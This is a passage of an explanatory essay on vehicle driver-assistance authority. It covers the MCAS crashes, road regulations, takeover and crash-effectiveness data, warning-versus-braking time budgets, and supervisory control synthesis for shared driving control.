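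Hard limits help in an emergency such as an imminent collision with the ground, because the pilot can pull the stick fully back while the computers keep the wings from stalling. This protection depends on accurate readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 cruising off Western Australia suddenly pitched nose-down twice. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report traced both events to false angle-of-attack readings from one of the aircraft's three air data units, which the flight control software failed to filter out. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured.

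The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious example. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down automatically when the angle of attack appeared too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, after another false reading triggered MCAS.

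In principle, the pilots had the final say. Switches on the control column interrupted MCAS, and two other switches could cut off the electric motor it used. But MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the column switches, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Pulling back the control column, which stopped automatic nose-down movements on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. A driver could be in a similar position if she does not know what is turning her steering wheel or how to stop it.

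When the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the aircraft back into service in 2020, it required changes that correspond closely to the terms in the calculation. The software now compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree, which makes it less likely to act on a false hazard. To limit the harm when it acts wrongly, MCAS also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never more strongly than the pilots can counter with the column.

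### What the rules require

Road traffic law starts from the driver's authority. Inagaki and Sheridan cite the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. They point out that a strict reading would rule out a machine that chooses and carries out an action by itself. An amendment that took effect in 2016 relaxed this requirement by accepting systems that influence the driving if they meet international technical regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

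UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, is stricter about assistance. The driver must be able to override it at any time by deliberate action. For functions such as lane keeping, this must take no more than 50 newtons of force at the steering wheel, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram object. That is about twelve times the maximum force in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment, so the rule allows quite strong guidance. But a car could not use hard protection as a steering assistance function.

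UN Regulation 171 has applied to Level 2 systems since 2024. It requires them to let the driver override them, monitor whether she is paying attention, and warn her with increasing urgency if she is not. Amendments in 2025 extended the regulation to manoeuvres that the system itself starts on motorways. The driver can still override the system, but her task changes because a lane change can now begin without her request, and if she is distracted, nobody will stop a bad one.

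In the United States, the emergency-braking standard FMVSS 127 requires automation to intervene directly. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to fit new cars and light trucks with automatic braking that responds to vehicles and pedestrians from September 2029. A carmakers' trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

The standard also limits needless braking. In tests where the car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars, the system must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to the driver's own braking. Sustained for a second, 0.25 g would slow the car by about 9 km/h. The standard therefore limits one of the harms in the expected-harm comparison, at least in those two situations.

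### How drivers take over on real roads

A right to override is useful only if the driver can exercise it in time. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from assistance on real roads. The recordings came from 364 drivers, and about two-thirds involved factory-fitted systems. Wang and Zhou focused on 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping her lane or following another vehicle, excluding those where she was about to turn, change lane or stop at a light.

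In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, during which the driver and the system were both acting on the car. This suggests that overriding usually works as drivers would expect, with the system giving way when they brake or steer.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, in which time a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 36 metres.

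Some of this is unavoidable, since braking takes time to slow a car. Wang and Zhou also cannot tell what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on, so their data do not show that taking over made matters worse. However, the data show that a car that withdraws all its help as soon as the driver touches a control may do so while the danger is still growing. Wang and Zhou suggest that the car keep assessing the danger during this period and add to the driver's braking if it is too weak. HAVEit had a related safeguard. When the automation started a handover, it gave up control only after detecting that the driver had taken over, for example by applying force to the steering wheel.

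The recordings also provide evidence about how reliable a car's sensors are. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers and classed 323 as rapid approaches to a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the video showed a clearly relevant vehicle, but the recorded data missed it, picked it up late or did not match it. The recordings do not reveal which component was at fault, or whether the factory system had the same information internally. If it did, its estimate of the hazard would have been wrong when accuracy mattered most, and an automation with the final say might have overridden the driver and kept going.

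### Who is responsible?

*Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions* (Strasser, 2021) describes a dispute among philosophers over whether artificial systems can bear moral responsibility. Some deny that they can, while others discuss the conditions under which such a system might count as a moral agent. Courts and crash investigators have the more immediate problem of dividing responsibility between the driver and the people who made the car.

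The case for holding the driver responsible is that she chose to use the assistance and could have overridden it. Clear responsibility also gives her a reason to keep watching the road. If she and the manufacturer share responsibility without a clear division, she may assume the car will deal with a hazard while its designers have assumed she will. The investigators of the Jiangxi crash reasoned similarly when they named the driver's distraction and over-reliance as primary causes.

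Inagaki and Sheridan argue, however, that it may be unwise to blame people merely because they had all the authority when they had too little time to decide and act. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* quotes rules that go further, assigning shared responsibility to the people who design, develop and deploy computer artefacts. Designers decide how strongly the car resists the driver, what information it gives her and how it behaves when its sensors disagree, and she cannot change any of this while driving.

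The second argument is stronger when the driver had no real chance to intervene. The Jiangxi driver had his hands off the wheel for thirteen seconds, which was enough time to notice a stationary trailer, so it is reasonable to hold him partly responsible. The Lion Air pilots were fighting a system that their manuals did not mention, so their formal power to switch it off is a poor reason to blame them. Under hard protection, the driver could not intervene, and responsibility for a wrong decision would fall on whoever designed the system. That gives manufacturers a reason to prefer warnings and soft protection, even where a hard override would prevent more crashes.

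## Should the automation warn the driver or act itself?

A warning leaves the driver in charge, but it prevents a crash only if she notices it and acts in time. Automatic braking doesn't have to wait for her, but it sometimes brakes when there is no danger. The choice between them depends partly on how many seconds are left before a collision.

### The time budget

Consider again the driver doing 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind a lorry doing 15. The gap is closing at 15 metres per second. Suppose her car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. While she slows to the lorry's speed, the gap shrinks by

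closing speed² / (2 × braking) = 15² / (2 × 8) ≈ 14 metres

If a warning sounds now and she takes 1.5 seconds to brake, the gap first shrinks by 22.5 metres, and the remaining 22.5 metres are enough to avoid hitting the lorry. If she takes 2.5 seconds, only 7.5 metres remain, and she hits the lorry while still closing at about 10 metres per second (37 km/h).

The same calculation gives the latest moment at which each response can still prevent the crash:

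latest time to collision for automatic braking = closing speed / (2 × braking)

latest time to collision for a warning = reaction time + closing speed / (2 × braking)

| Who brakes | Latest gap | Latest time to collision | Time left when the gap is 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, immediately | 14.1 m | 0.94 s | 2.06 s |
| Driver, after 1.5 s | 36.6 m | 2.44 s | 0.56 s |
| Driver, after 2.5 s | 51.6 m | 3.44 s | None (0.44 s too late) |

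The automation can therefore wait two more seconds and still prevent the crash. In that time the sensors can gather more evidence, and the driver may brake or change lanes unaided. A warning has to come earlier, when the danger is less certain, and earlier still if it must also protect drivers who react slowly.

These figures assume a dry, straight road, accurate sensors, and brakes that reach full force at once. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, every gap in the table grows by 4.5 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 28 metres to lose the closing speed, and a warning at 45 metres is too late for a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds.

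The most important assumption is that the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed. Suppose it starts braking at 8 metres per second squared just as the warning sounds. It stops in 14 metres, while the driver's car needs 56 metres. With the 45-metre gap, she has 59 metres of room, so her car must start braking within about a tenth of a second, which is faster than any driver can respond to a warning.

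### What crash records show

The best evidence on warning and braking comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), whose members are carmakers and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses the partnership's data, which combine carmakers' equipment records with American police reports. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) covers 93 models and crashes in 13 states. It estimates how much less often cars with each system ran into the back of another vehicle than cars with neither.

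| Crashes | Reduction with warning only (95% interval) | Reduction with warning and automatic braking (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% (13 to 20) | 49% (48 to 50) |
| With any injury | 19% (13 to 25) | 53% (51 to 54) |
| With serious or fatal injury | 21% (−7 to 41) | 42% (33 to 50) |

Of every 100 crashes that would have happened without either system, 84 still happened with a warning alone and 51 with a warning and braking. Adding braking prevented about 39 per cent of the crashes that remained with a warning alone. The advantage is less certain for serious crashes, because there were too few to measure the effect of a warning precisely.

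The figures also give a rough estimate of how often drivers respond in time. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the number of crashes a warning prevents equals the number automatic braking would prevent times the share of drivers who heed the warning. Dividing the 16 for warnings by the 49 for automatic braking puts that share at about a third, far below the 80 per cent assumed in the earlier example. But this assumes the two groups of cars were otherwise alike, and they may not have been.

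PARTS had no reliable record of how far each car had travelled, so it used a method called quasi-induced exposure. The analysts compared the number of crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead with the number in which it was hit from behind. The second number serves as a control because a car's automatic braking for hazards ahead should have little effect on how often other vehicles run into it. If two groups of cars are hit from behind equally often, they have probably spent about the same amount of time in traffic.

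The counts in PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) show how this works:

- Cars with automatic braking: 115,248 striking crashes / 364,432 control crashes = 0.316
- Cars without it: 467,649 striking crashes / 618,350 control crashes = 0.756

The first ratio is 58 per cent lower than the second. PARTS adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the model year, which brought the estimate down to 49 per cent. So some of the raw difference came from things other than automatic braking. Newer cars, for example, tend to crash less and are more likely to have it.

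An adjustment can only account for differences recorded in the data. Cautious buyers may have been more willing to pay for the system when it was optional, and police reports contain little information about how cautiously someone usually drives. The records also don't show whether the driver had switched the system off.

The control crashes could be misleading too. If automatic braking caused other vehicles to hit the car from behind 10 per cent more often, the method would overstate its benefit, and the true reduction would be about 44 per cent. In 2022, PARTS repeated the analysis with angled crashes at intersections as the control and got similar results, so a large error of that kind is unlikely.

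The carmakers have an obvious interest in good results. According to NHTSA's *PARTS* page, the partnership makes decisions by consensus, with one vote per participant. However, the insurance industry's researchers also found a large benefit. Krisher (2022) reports in *We could cut rear-enders in half* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that automatic braking cut pickups' rear-end crash rates by 43 per cent.

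The 2025 study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Its estimated reduction rose from 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023. The trend is probably real, but it depends on the assumption that the general improvement in newer cars continued at its earlier rate. The analysts made this assumption, and subtracted that improvement, because almost all the newest cars had automatic braking, which left few similar cars without it for comparison. PARTS also could not repeat the comparison with warning-only cars, because too few new models had a warning without braking.

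The benefit also depends on the road and the driver. In the 2022 data, automatic braking with a warning prevented 50 per cent of rear-end crashes on straight roads but only 34 per cent on bends, where sensors may have more trouble identifying the vehicle ahead. The figure was also 34 per cent for drivers aged 75 and over, which is harder to explain because automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's age. Part of the measured benefit may come from drivers responding to the warning, or older drivers may have different kinds of crashes.

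PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in 495,253 rear-end crashes. Cars with automatic braking made up a larger-than-usual share of crashes involving older drivers, bends, and snowy or icy roads. The study did not measure effectiveness directly, but the icy-road result is what the time budget predicts, because halving the available braking doubles the distance the car needs to brake.

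### Lanes and lorries

The case for intervention is much weaker for steering. In 2022, PARTS estimated that lane-departure warning alone reduced single-vehicle road-departure crashes by 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from −2 to 8. With lane-keeping assistance as well, the estimated reduction was 8 per cent. The 2025 study produced smaller estimates, and its crash counts show how much those estimates depend on the study's adjustments.

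| System | Raw difference in crash ratio | Estimated reduction after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning only | 8% | 2% (−1 to 5) |
| Warning and lane-keeping | 32% | 5% (3 to 8) |
| Warning, lane-keeping and lane-centring | 40% | 4% (1 to 8) |

The adjustments removed about a sixth of the raw effect for automatic braking, but most of it for lane-keeping. The small lane-keeping benefit that remains could therefore change considerably if the analysts left out an important factor. PARTS noticed in 2022 that its lane results varied a lot depending on which factors it included. The intervals for warning and lane-keeping also overlap, so the results are only weak evidence that steering assistance prevents more crashes than a warning.

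Drivers switching lane systems off may explain part of the difference from braking. The 2022 report cites evidence that drivers may switch these systems off about half the time but usually leave collision warning and automatic braking on. If the lane systems were off half the time, and those drivers were otherwise similar, a measured reduction of 5 per cent would mean a reduction of about 10 per cent when the systems were on.

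Large lorries are an exception to the braking results. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) summarises research on about 25,000 heavy lorries operated by 62 American companies from 2017 to 2019. The researchers calculated crashes per mile directly from video and mileage records. Collision warning was associated with 44 per cent fewer rear-end crashes and automatic braking with 41 per cent fewer. For all reportable crashes, the reductions were 22 per cent with warning and 12 per cent with braking.

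Automatic braking had no visible advantage over a warning in these lorries. Professional drivers may respond better to warnings, or the companies that bought each system may have differed in other ways, such as training. The braking systems also dated from 2019 or earlier. The benefit measured in cars may therefore not apply to every vehicle and driver.

Counting only the crashes that still happened would also miss some of the benefit. Both systems cut the lorry's speed by more than half between the intervention and the impact, which removed more than three quarters of its kinetic energy.

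### Speed limits

Speeding usually doesn't put the driver within a second or two of a collision, which removes the strongest argument for direct intervention, that she has no time to respond. Intelligent speed assistance uses a camera, a digital map or both to identify the speed limit. An advisory system displays the limit or warns the driver when she exceeds it. An overridable system reduces engine power or makes the accelerator pedal push back, but she can still go faster by pressing harder. A mandatory system does not let her exceed the limit.

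Sweden's road administration ran a trial from 1999 to 2002 with about 5,000 vehicles in four towns. Most vehicles in Umeå warned drivers with light and sound, while those in Lund had an accelerator pedal that resisted at the speed limit. Drivers slowed down with both types. The administration estimated that injuries in towns could fall by about 20 per cent if every vehicle had such a system.

In British trials, 79 drivers used an overridable system for several months. It reduced speeding, but Lai and Carsten at the University of Leeds found that drivers tended to override it on the roads where they needed it most. This is a serious safety weakness, since the drivers who most want to speed are probably the ones who will override the system.

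In 2005, Carsten and Tate estimated that if every British vehicle had the technology, a mandatory system would prevent 20 per cent of injury crashes and an advisory or overridable one about 10 per cent. They calculated these figures from the expected change in speeds, so the evidence is weaker than the crash counts for braking. But the figures suggest that a right to override could reduce the safety benefit by about half.

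The European Union kept that right. It has required intelligent speed assistance in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars sold there since July 2024. Manufacturers may use a visual warning followed by a sound or vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or automatic speed control. The driver must be able to override the system with the accelerator and switch it off, but it switches on again each time the car starts.

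This is a reasonable compromise while cars still misidentify speed limits. Suppose a car's camera on a motorway reads a 50 km/h sign meant for the slip road. An advisory system would beep unnecessarily, and an overridable one would make the driver press the accelerator harder. A mandatory one could slow the car to 50 km/h in traffic moving at 120 km/h.

### When the car brakes for nothing

False emergency braking can be more dangerous because it is sudden. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and false braking. A communication fault between two chips in the car's computer could make the software misjudge the speed of other vehicles.

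Suppose a car is following another at a distance of 60 metres, with both travelling at 30 metres per second. The closing speed is zero, so there is no reason to brake. If the software wrongly calculates that the vehicle ahead is coming towards the car at 5 metres per second, it gets a closing speed of 35 metres per second. Avoiding a collision at that closing speed would take 77 metres, which is more than the gap, so the software brakes immediately.

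False braking affects cars from more than one manufacturer. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 after owners of Honda Accords and CR-Vs reported that their cars had braked with nothing in the way, and in 2024 it expanded the investigation to about three million vehicles. Neither the investigation nor the owners' complaints provide a reliable rate of false braking. The PARTS results suggest that automatic braking prevents many more rear-end crashes than it causes, but sudden false braking can still endanger a driver with a lorry close behind.

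Some needless braking happens even when the sensors are right. Suppose the driver intends to overtake and needs to move two metres sideways. At a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this takes about 0.9 seconds. If she is closing on the vehicle ahead at 25 metres per second, automatic braking has to start about 1.6 seconds before the collision to prevent it. From then until about 0.9 seconds before the collision, she can still avoid it by steering but not by braking. To prevent a crash when the driver does nothing, the software must brake while she could still steer clear, so it will sometimes interrupt a safe overtaking manoeuvre.

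Stricter requirements can make this trade-off harder. *Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* describes the American braking standard, which covers speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). To avoid a stationary vehicle at that speed with the same braking as before, a car has to start braking 48 metres away, 1.7 seconds before it would hit the vehicle. The paper reports that no system on the market met the requirements at the time of writing. Manufacturers will need sensors that identify hazards earlier and more reliably.

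Drivers may also pay less attention if they expect the car to save them. The 49 per cent reduction with automatic emergency braking already accounts for any extra crashes of the same kind that occurred because drivers followed more closely or looked away more often. It does not account for other kinds of crash caused by carelessness.

Continuous assistance gives drivers more opportunity to become dependent on it. The simulator drivers who had strong continuous guidance steered worst when it stopped, and Zhou and colleagues found that drivers generally braked later when the computer shared control.

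Evidence of lasting skill loss is clearer for pilots. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that their hand-eye skills had held up fairly well after years of automated flying. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Automatic emergency braking is unlikely to have the same effect on drivers, because they still do all the ordinary braking. Systems that drive for long periods are a greater concern.

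### When the driver does not respond

A warning that comes too late leaves the driver no time to act, but if the car warns earlier, more of its warnings will be unnecessary, and she may start to ignore them or switch them off. Researchers call this alarm fatigue. In the time-budget example, a warning for a driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds has to sound when the gap is 51.6 metres. An attentive driver may already be preparing to change lanes at that distance and would find the warning a nuisance.

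The time a driver needs to respond is hardest to predict when she has not been driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how people take over from automation. It defines takeover time as the time between the car's request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In one set of 520 cases it cites, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

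With the average time of 2.72 seconds, the gap in the lorry example would shrink by 41 metres before the driver responded. She would need another 14 metres to brake, so a request at 45 metres would come too late. She might need even more distance, because her first movement of the pedal may not be full braking.

Designing for the average takeover time would leave many drivers without enough time. Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times are usually skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than the rest. The average also depends on traffic. In one experiment with young drivers who had no other task, it rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 in heavy traffic. The average was much shorter, at 1.14 seconds, in reports of 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles, but those drivers were probably testing the vehicles and expecting to take over, so ordinary drivers may be slower.

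Giving every driver a very long warning doesn't fully solve the problem either. Drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm, and beyond a certain point extra time helps little. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long the driver will need in the current situation and adding a safety margin. This makes sense, but the margin has to be large if the prediction is poor.

Short warnings also affect what drivers decide to do. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked 315 people to rate the possible gains and losses from different choices, such as avoiding a collision or taking a shorter route. They then ran two driving-simulator experiments, with 54 participants each, in which the automation made suggestions that were sometimes wrong.

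The researchers scored each decision by weighting these ratings by the automation's accuracy. For example, suppose the automation is right 80 per cent of the time. If a driver rates following its advice at +8 when it is right and −2 when it is wrong, the decision scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6. The decision with the highest score is best.

With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers came close to the best possible score. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding a collision whatever the automation recommended. This is sensible if the danger is real, but a driver who swerves at every urgent alarm may create a new danger when the alarm is false. Because drivers simplify their choices under time pressure, detailed advice is also of little use in the last few seconds, when they can probably act only on a plain warning.

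Zhang and colleagues also tried voice alerts that became more urgent as drivers' decisions got worse. The alerts improved decisions somewhat, which is encouraging for graded warnings, but a study of eight people is far too small to settle how a car should use them.

### Warning first, then acting

Many systems warn the driver while she can still avoid the crash, and intervene if she does not. In the lorry example, a car designed for a driver reaction time of 1.5 seconds would warn by the time the gap reached 36.6 metres and brake by the time it reached 14.1 metres. The supervisor described in a later section works similarly, with nominal, advisory and intervention modes.

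Crash records support this approach for rear-end collisions. Every car with automatic braking in the PARTS studies also had a collision warning, so the 49 per cent reduction is evidence for the combination, and the studies cannot show how much the warning contributed. But a warning has little downside if false alarms are rare, and it gives an attentive driver the chance to brake more gently or steer around the danger.

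Dynamic brake support is a useful step between a warning and full automatic braking. It adds force when the driver is braking too weakly to avoid a collision. PARTS found that automatic braking was less effective in models that had failed the US government's test of this function. Those models may have had poorer sensors or brakes in general, so brake support itself may not explain the difference. Still, brake support is easier to justify than an unprompted intervention, because the driver has already shown that she wants to slow down.

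When time is short, the car should warn the driver and act at once rather than go through every step in turn. If the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly and only a tenth of a second remains, the car should brake as it sounds the alarm, because waiting for the driver to respond would use up that time. When the automation has been driving and reaches its limits, it should start slowing down as it asks the driver to take over, provided that the traffic behind allows it, because the driver may not respond within two or three seconds.

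For steering, the evidence supports escalating more cautiously. Lane-keeping has shown only a small benefit, too little to justify the risks of hard protection, so the better second step after a warning is a brief torque that the driver can overpower. With speed limits, there is usually time to warn the driver and then resist gently, so the case for taking the decision away from her is even weaker.

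The right moment to move from one step to the next also depends on the driver's attention. If the car detects that she is looking at the road, it could wait until 36.6 metres to warn her about the lorry, sparing her some unnecessary alarms. If she is looking at her phone, it should warn her at 51.6 metres. But if the camera system wrongly classifies a distracted driver as attentive, the warning will come a second too late, and only automatic braking can prevent the crash.

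## How is supervisory logic computed from a specification?

The finite-state machine described earlier sounded a chime when the time to collision fell below 4 seconds and braked when it fell below 1.5 seconds. An engineer could choose such thresholds by hand and test them in thousands of simulated situations, but still miss a case where they fail.

In synthesis, an engineer supplies a model of the car and the traffic, and a specification of what must always or eventually happen. An algorithm either finds a supervisor that satisfies the specification in that model or reports that none exists. Krook (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Tactical Planners for Automated Cars*, contrasts this with formal verification, where engineers design the software and an algorithm looks for a case in which the software violates the specification.

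### Driving as a game

Synthesis algorithms often treat the problem as a two-player game. The supervisor has the controllable actions, which it can prevent or impose, and its opponent has the uncontrollable ones. Braking by the vehicle ahead is always uncontrollable, but the driver's actions may be either, depending on the car. Her steering is controllable in a steer-by-wire car, where the software can block it, but uncontrollable if the car has an ordinary steering column and a motor too weak to override her.

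The guarantee has to cover everything the driver and the traffic can do in the model, so the algorithm assumes they will take the worst possible actions, even though they are not trying to cause a crash. An unlikely crash therefore counts as much as a likely one, whereas the expected-harm comparison in an earlier section weighed each outcome by its probability.

In a safety game, the supervisor wins if the system never enters a forbidden state, such as a collision, and loses otherwise. The winning region is the set of states from which the supervisor can win whatever the opponent does. It often excludes some states in which no collision has happened yet. For example, a car 10 metres behind a lorry and closing at 15 metres per second has not crashed, but it needs 14 metres to lose that speed. Unless it can steer around the lorry, it is already outside the winning region.

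The algorithm finds the winning region by elimination:

1. Start with every state that is not forbidden.
2. Remove each state from which the supervisor cannot guarantee that the next state will also be in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

Mathematicians call the final set a fixed point, because another pass would leave it unchanged. From any state in this set, the supervisor can keep the system inside it indefinitely. If the number of states is finite, the algorithm always finishes, because every pass except the last removes at least one state.

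### Three cells of road

Suppose a model divides the gap to the car ahead into cells. The gap can be 1, 2 or 3 cells, and 0 is a crash. In each step, the driver closes the gap by one cell, holds it, or widens it by one. The lead car then either keeps its speed or brakes, which shrinks the gap by one cell. Any gap above 3 counts as 3. For now, assume the supervisor can block any of the driver's moves, and the driver then makes one of the others.

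| Gap | Driver's move | Next gap if the lead car keeps its speed | Next gap if it brakes | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Close | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Hold | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Back off | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | Close | 1 | Crash | No |
| 2 | Hold | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Back off | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | Close | Crash | Crash | No |
| 1 | Hold | 1 | Crash | No |
| 1 | Back off | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The algorithm starts with gaps 1, 2 and 3. At each gap, the driver has at least one move that avoids a crash whatever the lead car does, so the first pass removes nothing and all three gaps are in the winning region. The algorithm then builds the supervisor by keeping every move that is certain to stay in that region. The driver can make any move at gap 3 and any move except closing in at gap 2, but must back off at gap 1.

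The computation takes longer if the lead car can brake hard enough to remove two cells from the gap. At gap 1, even backing off leads to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the first pass removes gap 1. At gap 2, the best the driver can guarantee is gap 1, which has already been removed, so the second pass removes gap 2. The third pass removes gap 3 for the same reason. The winning region is then empty, so no supervisor can satisfy the specification.

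An engineer who gets this result has to decide whether the task is impossible or the model's assumptions are too pessimistic. Here they are too pessimistic, because the model lets the lead car brake forever, whereas a real car stops. Adding the lead car's speed to the model would fix that but increase the number of states.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the engineer assumes that braking removes one cell when it can remove two, the algorithm produces the supervisor in the table. A driver who holds at gap 2, as the supervisor allows, can then hit the car ahead, even though the proof is correct for the model.

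### How much freedom the driver keeps

The supervisor in the table is maximally permissive, meaning that it forbids only what it must to stay safe. It blocks three of the nine combinations of gap and move. Each of those three can lead to a crash in a single step, so no safe supervisor for this model can allow any of them.

A supervisor that always made the driver back off would be just as safe, but it would block six combinations instead of three. This difference matters for shared control because the supervisor that blocks only three leaves the driver every choice that doesn't conflict with safety. She can follow at gap 2 or 3, and the designer does not have to guess which she prefers.

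A maximally permissive supervisor can still make for an unpleasant drive. At gap 3, it lets the driver close in. If the lead car then brakes, the gap falls to 1 and her only option is to back off. A more restrictive supervisor would intervene earlier but might prevent that sudden loss of choice. A maximally permissive supervisor can also block moves that would have turned out to be harmless. It blocks closing from gap 2 to gap 1 because the lead car could brake, even if the lead car never does.

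### Supervisory control theory

Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed the best-known theory of such supervisors in the 1980s. They model the system, called the plant, as a finite-state machine that changes state whenever an event occurs. After each event, the supervisor disables certain events, and the plant can then produce any one of those that remain.

Krook lists three properties that synthesis gives such a supervisor. It is controllable, meaning it never relies on disabling an uncontrollable event. It is nonblocking, so the system can always reach a state the designer marked as a goal. It is also maximally permissive, meaning it restricts the system no more than necessary. The algorithm removes states that violate either of the first two properties, and must repeat this because enforcing one can break the other.

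In the three-cell example, a designer might mark gap 3 as the goal. The supervisor is nonblocking because the driver can always return to gap 3 by backing off, provided that the lead car stops braking for long enough. Nonblocking means only that the goal stays reachable, so the driver may never get there. If the lead car brakes at every step, a driver at gap 1 backs off each time and stays at gap 1.

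The theory also does not require the two sides to take turns. Unless the model prevents it, the lead car could brake three times before the driver moved once. When Krook and co-workers modelled two cars on a circular road, they had to add a component just to make the two sides alternate.

### Reactive synthesis

Reactive synthesis usually starts from a specification in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Two requirements for the three-cell example would be:

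□ (gap > 0)

□◇ (gap = 3)

The upper formula forbids crashes. It is a safety property, which means a finite drive can disprove it. The lower formula requires the gap to keep returning to 3. It is a liveness property, which no finite drive can disprove because the gap might still return to 3 later.

If the car starts at gap 3, always backing off satisfies both formulas, because the gap stays at 3 even when the lead car brakes. From gap 1 or 2, however, no supervisor can guarantee the liveness property if the lead car may brake at every step. To cover those starting gaps, the engineer has to add an assumption about the lead car:

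□◇ (lead car does not brake) → □ (gap > 0) ∧ □◇ (gap = 3)

The specification requires that if the lead car keeps having moments when it does not brake, the gap never reaches 0 and keeps returning to 3. A controller can now satisfy this from any starting gap by always backing off, because the gap then stays the same when the lead car brakes and grows by one cell, up to 3, when it doesn't.

This formula belongs to a restricted class called GR(1), in which the controller guarantees certain behaviour if assumptions about its surroundings hold. Algorithms can solve GR(1) problems in polynomial time, much faster than temporal-logic problems in general. Krook found that the restriction was not an obstacle in his driving problems, although some requirements needed extra variables.

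The arrow means implication, which in ordinary logic is true whenever its left side is false, so a controller could satisfy the specification by making the assumption fail. For example, if the assumption is that the vehicle behind never brakes hard, the controller could cut in sharply, force that vehicle to brake hard, and so satisfy the specification without meeting any of its requirements. To prevent this, synthesis tools can use a stricter reading in which the controller must not be the first to break the safety rules.

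Reactive synthesis can thus guarantee that something will happen, while classical supervisory control guarantees only that it remains possible. A controller from reactive synthesis also typically gives one response to each input, whereas a maximally permissive supervisor may allow several. For example, a controller that always backs off satisfies the formula above but leaves the driver no choice. An engineer who wants to preserve the driver's freedom would have to write that into the specification.

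A supervisor leaves open which of the safe actions to take, so something else has to choose. Krook treats this as both an opportunity and a drawback. A fully automated car needs another piece of software to make the choice. With shared control, the driver is already there to make it, so supervisory control theory seems to suit shared control better than full automation.

Maximal permissiveness may also make missing requirements easier to spot. If the engineer forgets to forbid something, a maximally permissive supervisor will allow it. A controller with one response per input may happen to avoid the unwanted behaviour until the engineer adds an unrelated requirement and runs the synthesis again.

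### Emergency braking has to be forced

The three-cell example has so far assumed that the driver backs off when the supervisor blocks her other moves. A distracted driver may instead do nothing, which software cannot prevent even though it can disable the accelerator. The car then holds its gap.

If holding is uncontrollable and the supervisor can only disable events, not brake, the winning region is empty, so the supervisor cannot guarantee safety at any gap. At gap 1, the driver may hold while the lead car brakes, which causes a crash, so the first pass removes gap 1. Holding at gap 2 can lead to gap 1, and holding at gap 3 can lead to gap 2, so the next two passes remove those too.

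*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) adds the missing ability to force events. Some events are forcible, which means the supervisor can make them happen before other events do. An event can be forcible without being preventable. In the paper's example, a controller can order a plane to land within 15 minutes but cannot put off the landing forever.

In their theory, a specification is achievable if one of two conditions holds after every permitted sequence of events. Either no uncontrollable event can violate the specification, or the supervisor can force an event that satisfies the specification and rules out all unforcible events. In the three-cell example, gap 1 meets the second condition if the supervisor can brake. The winning region then includes all three gaps again. The supervisor does nothing at gap 3, disables the accelerator at gap 2 if the driver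 tries to close in, and applies the brakes at gap 1.

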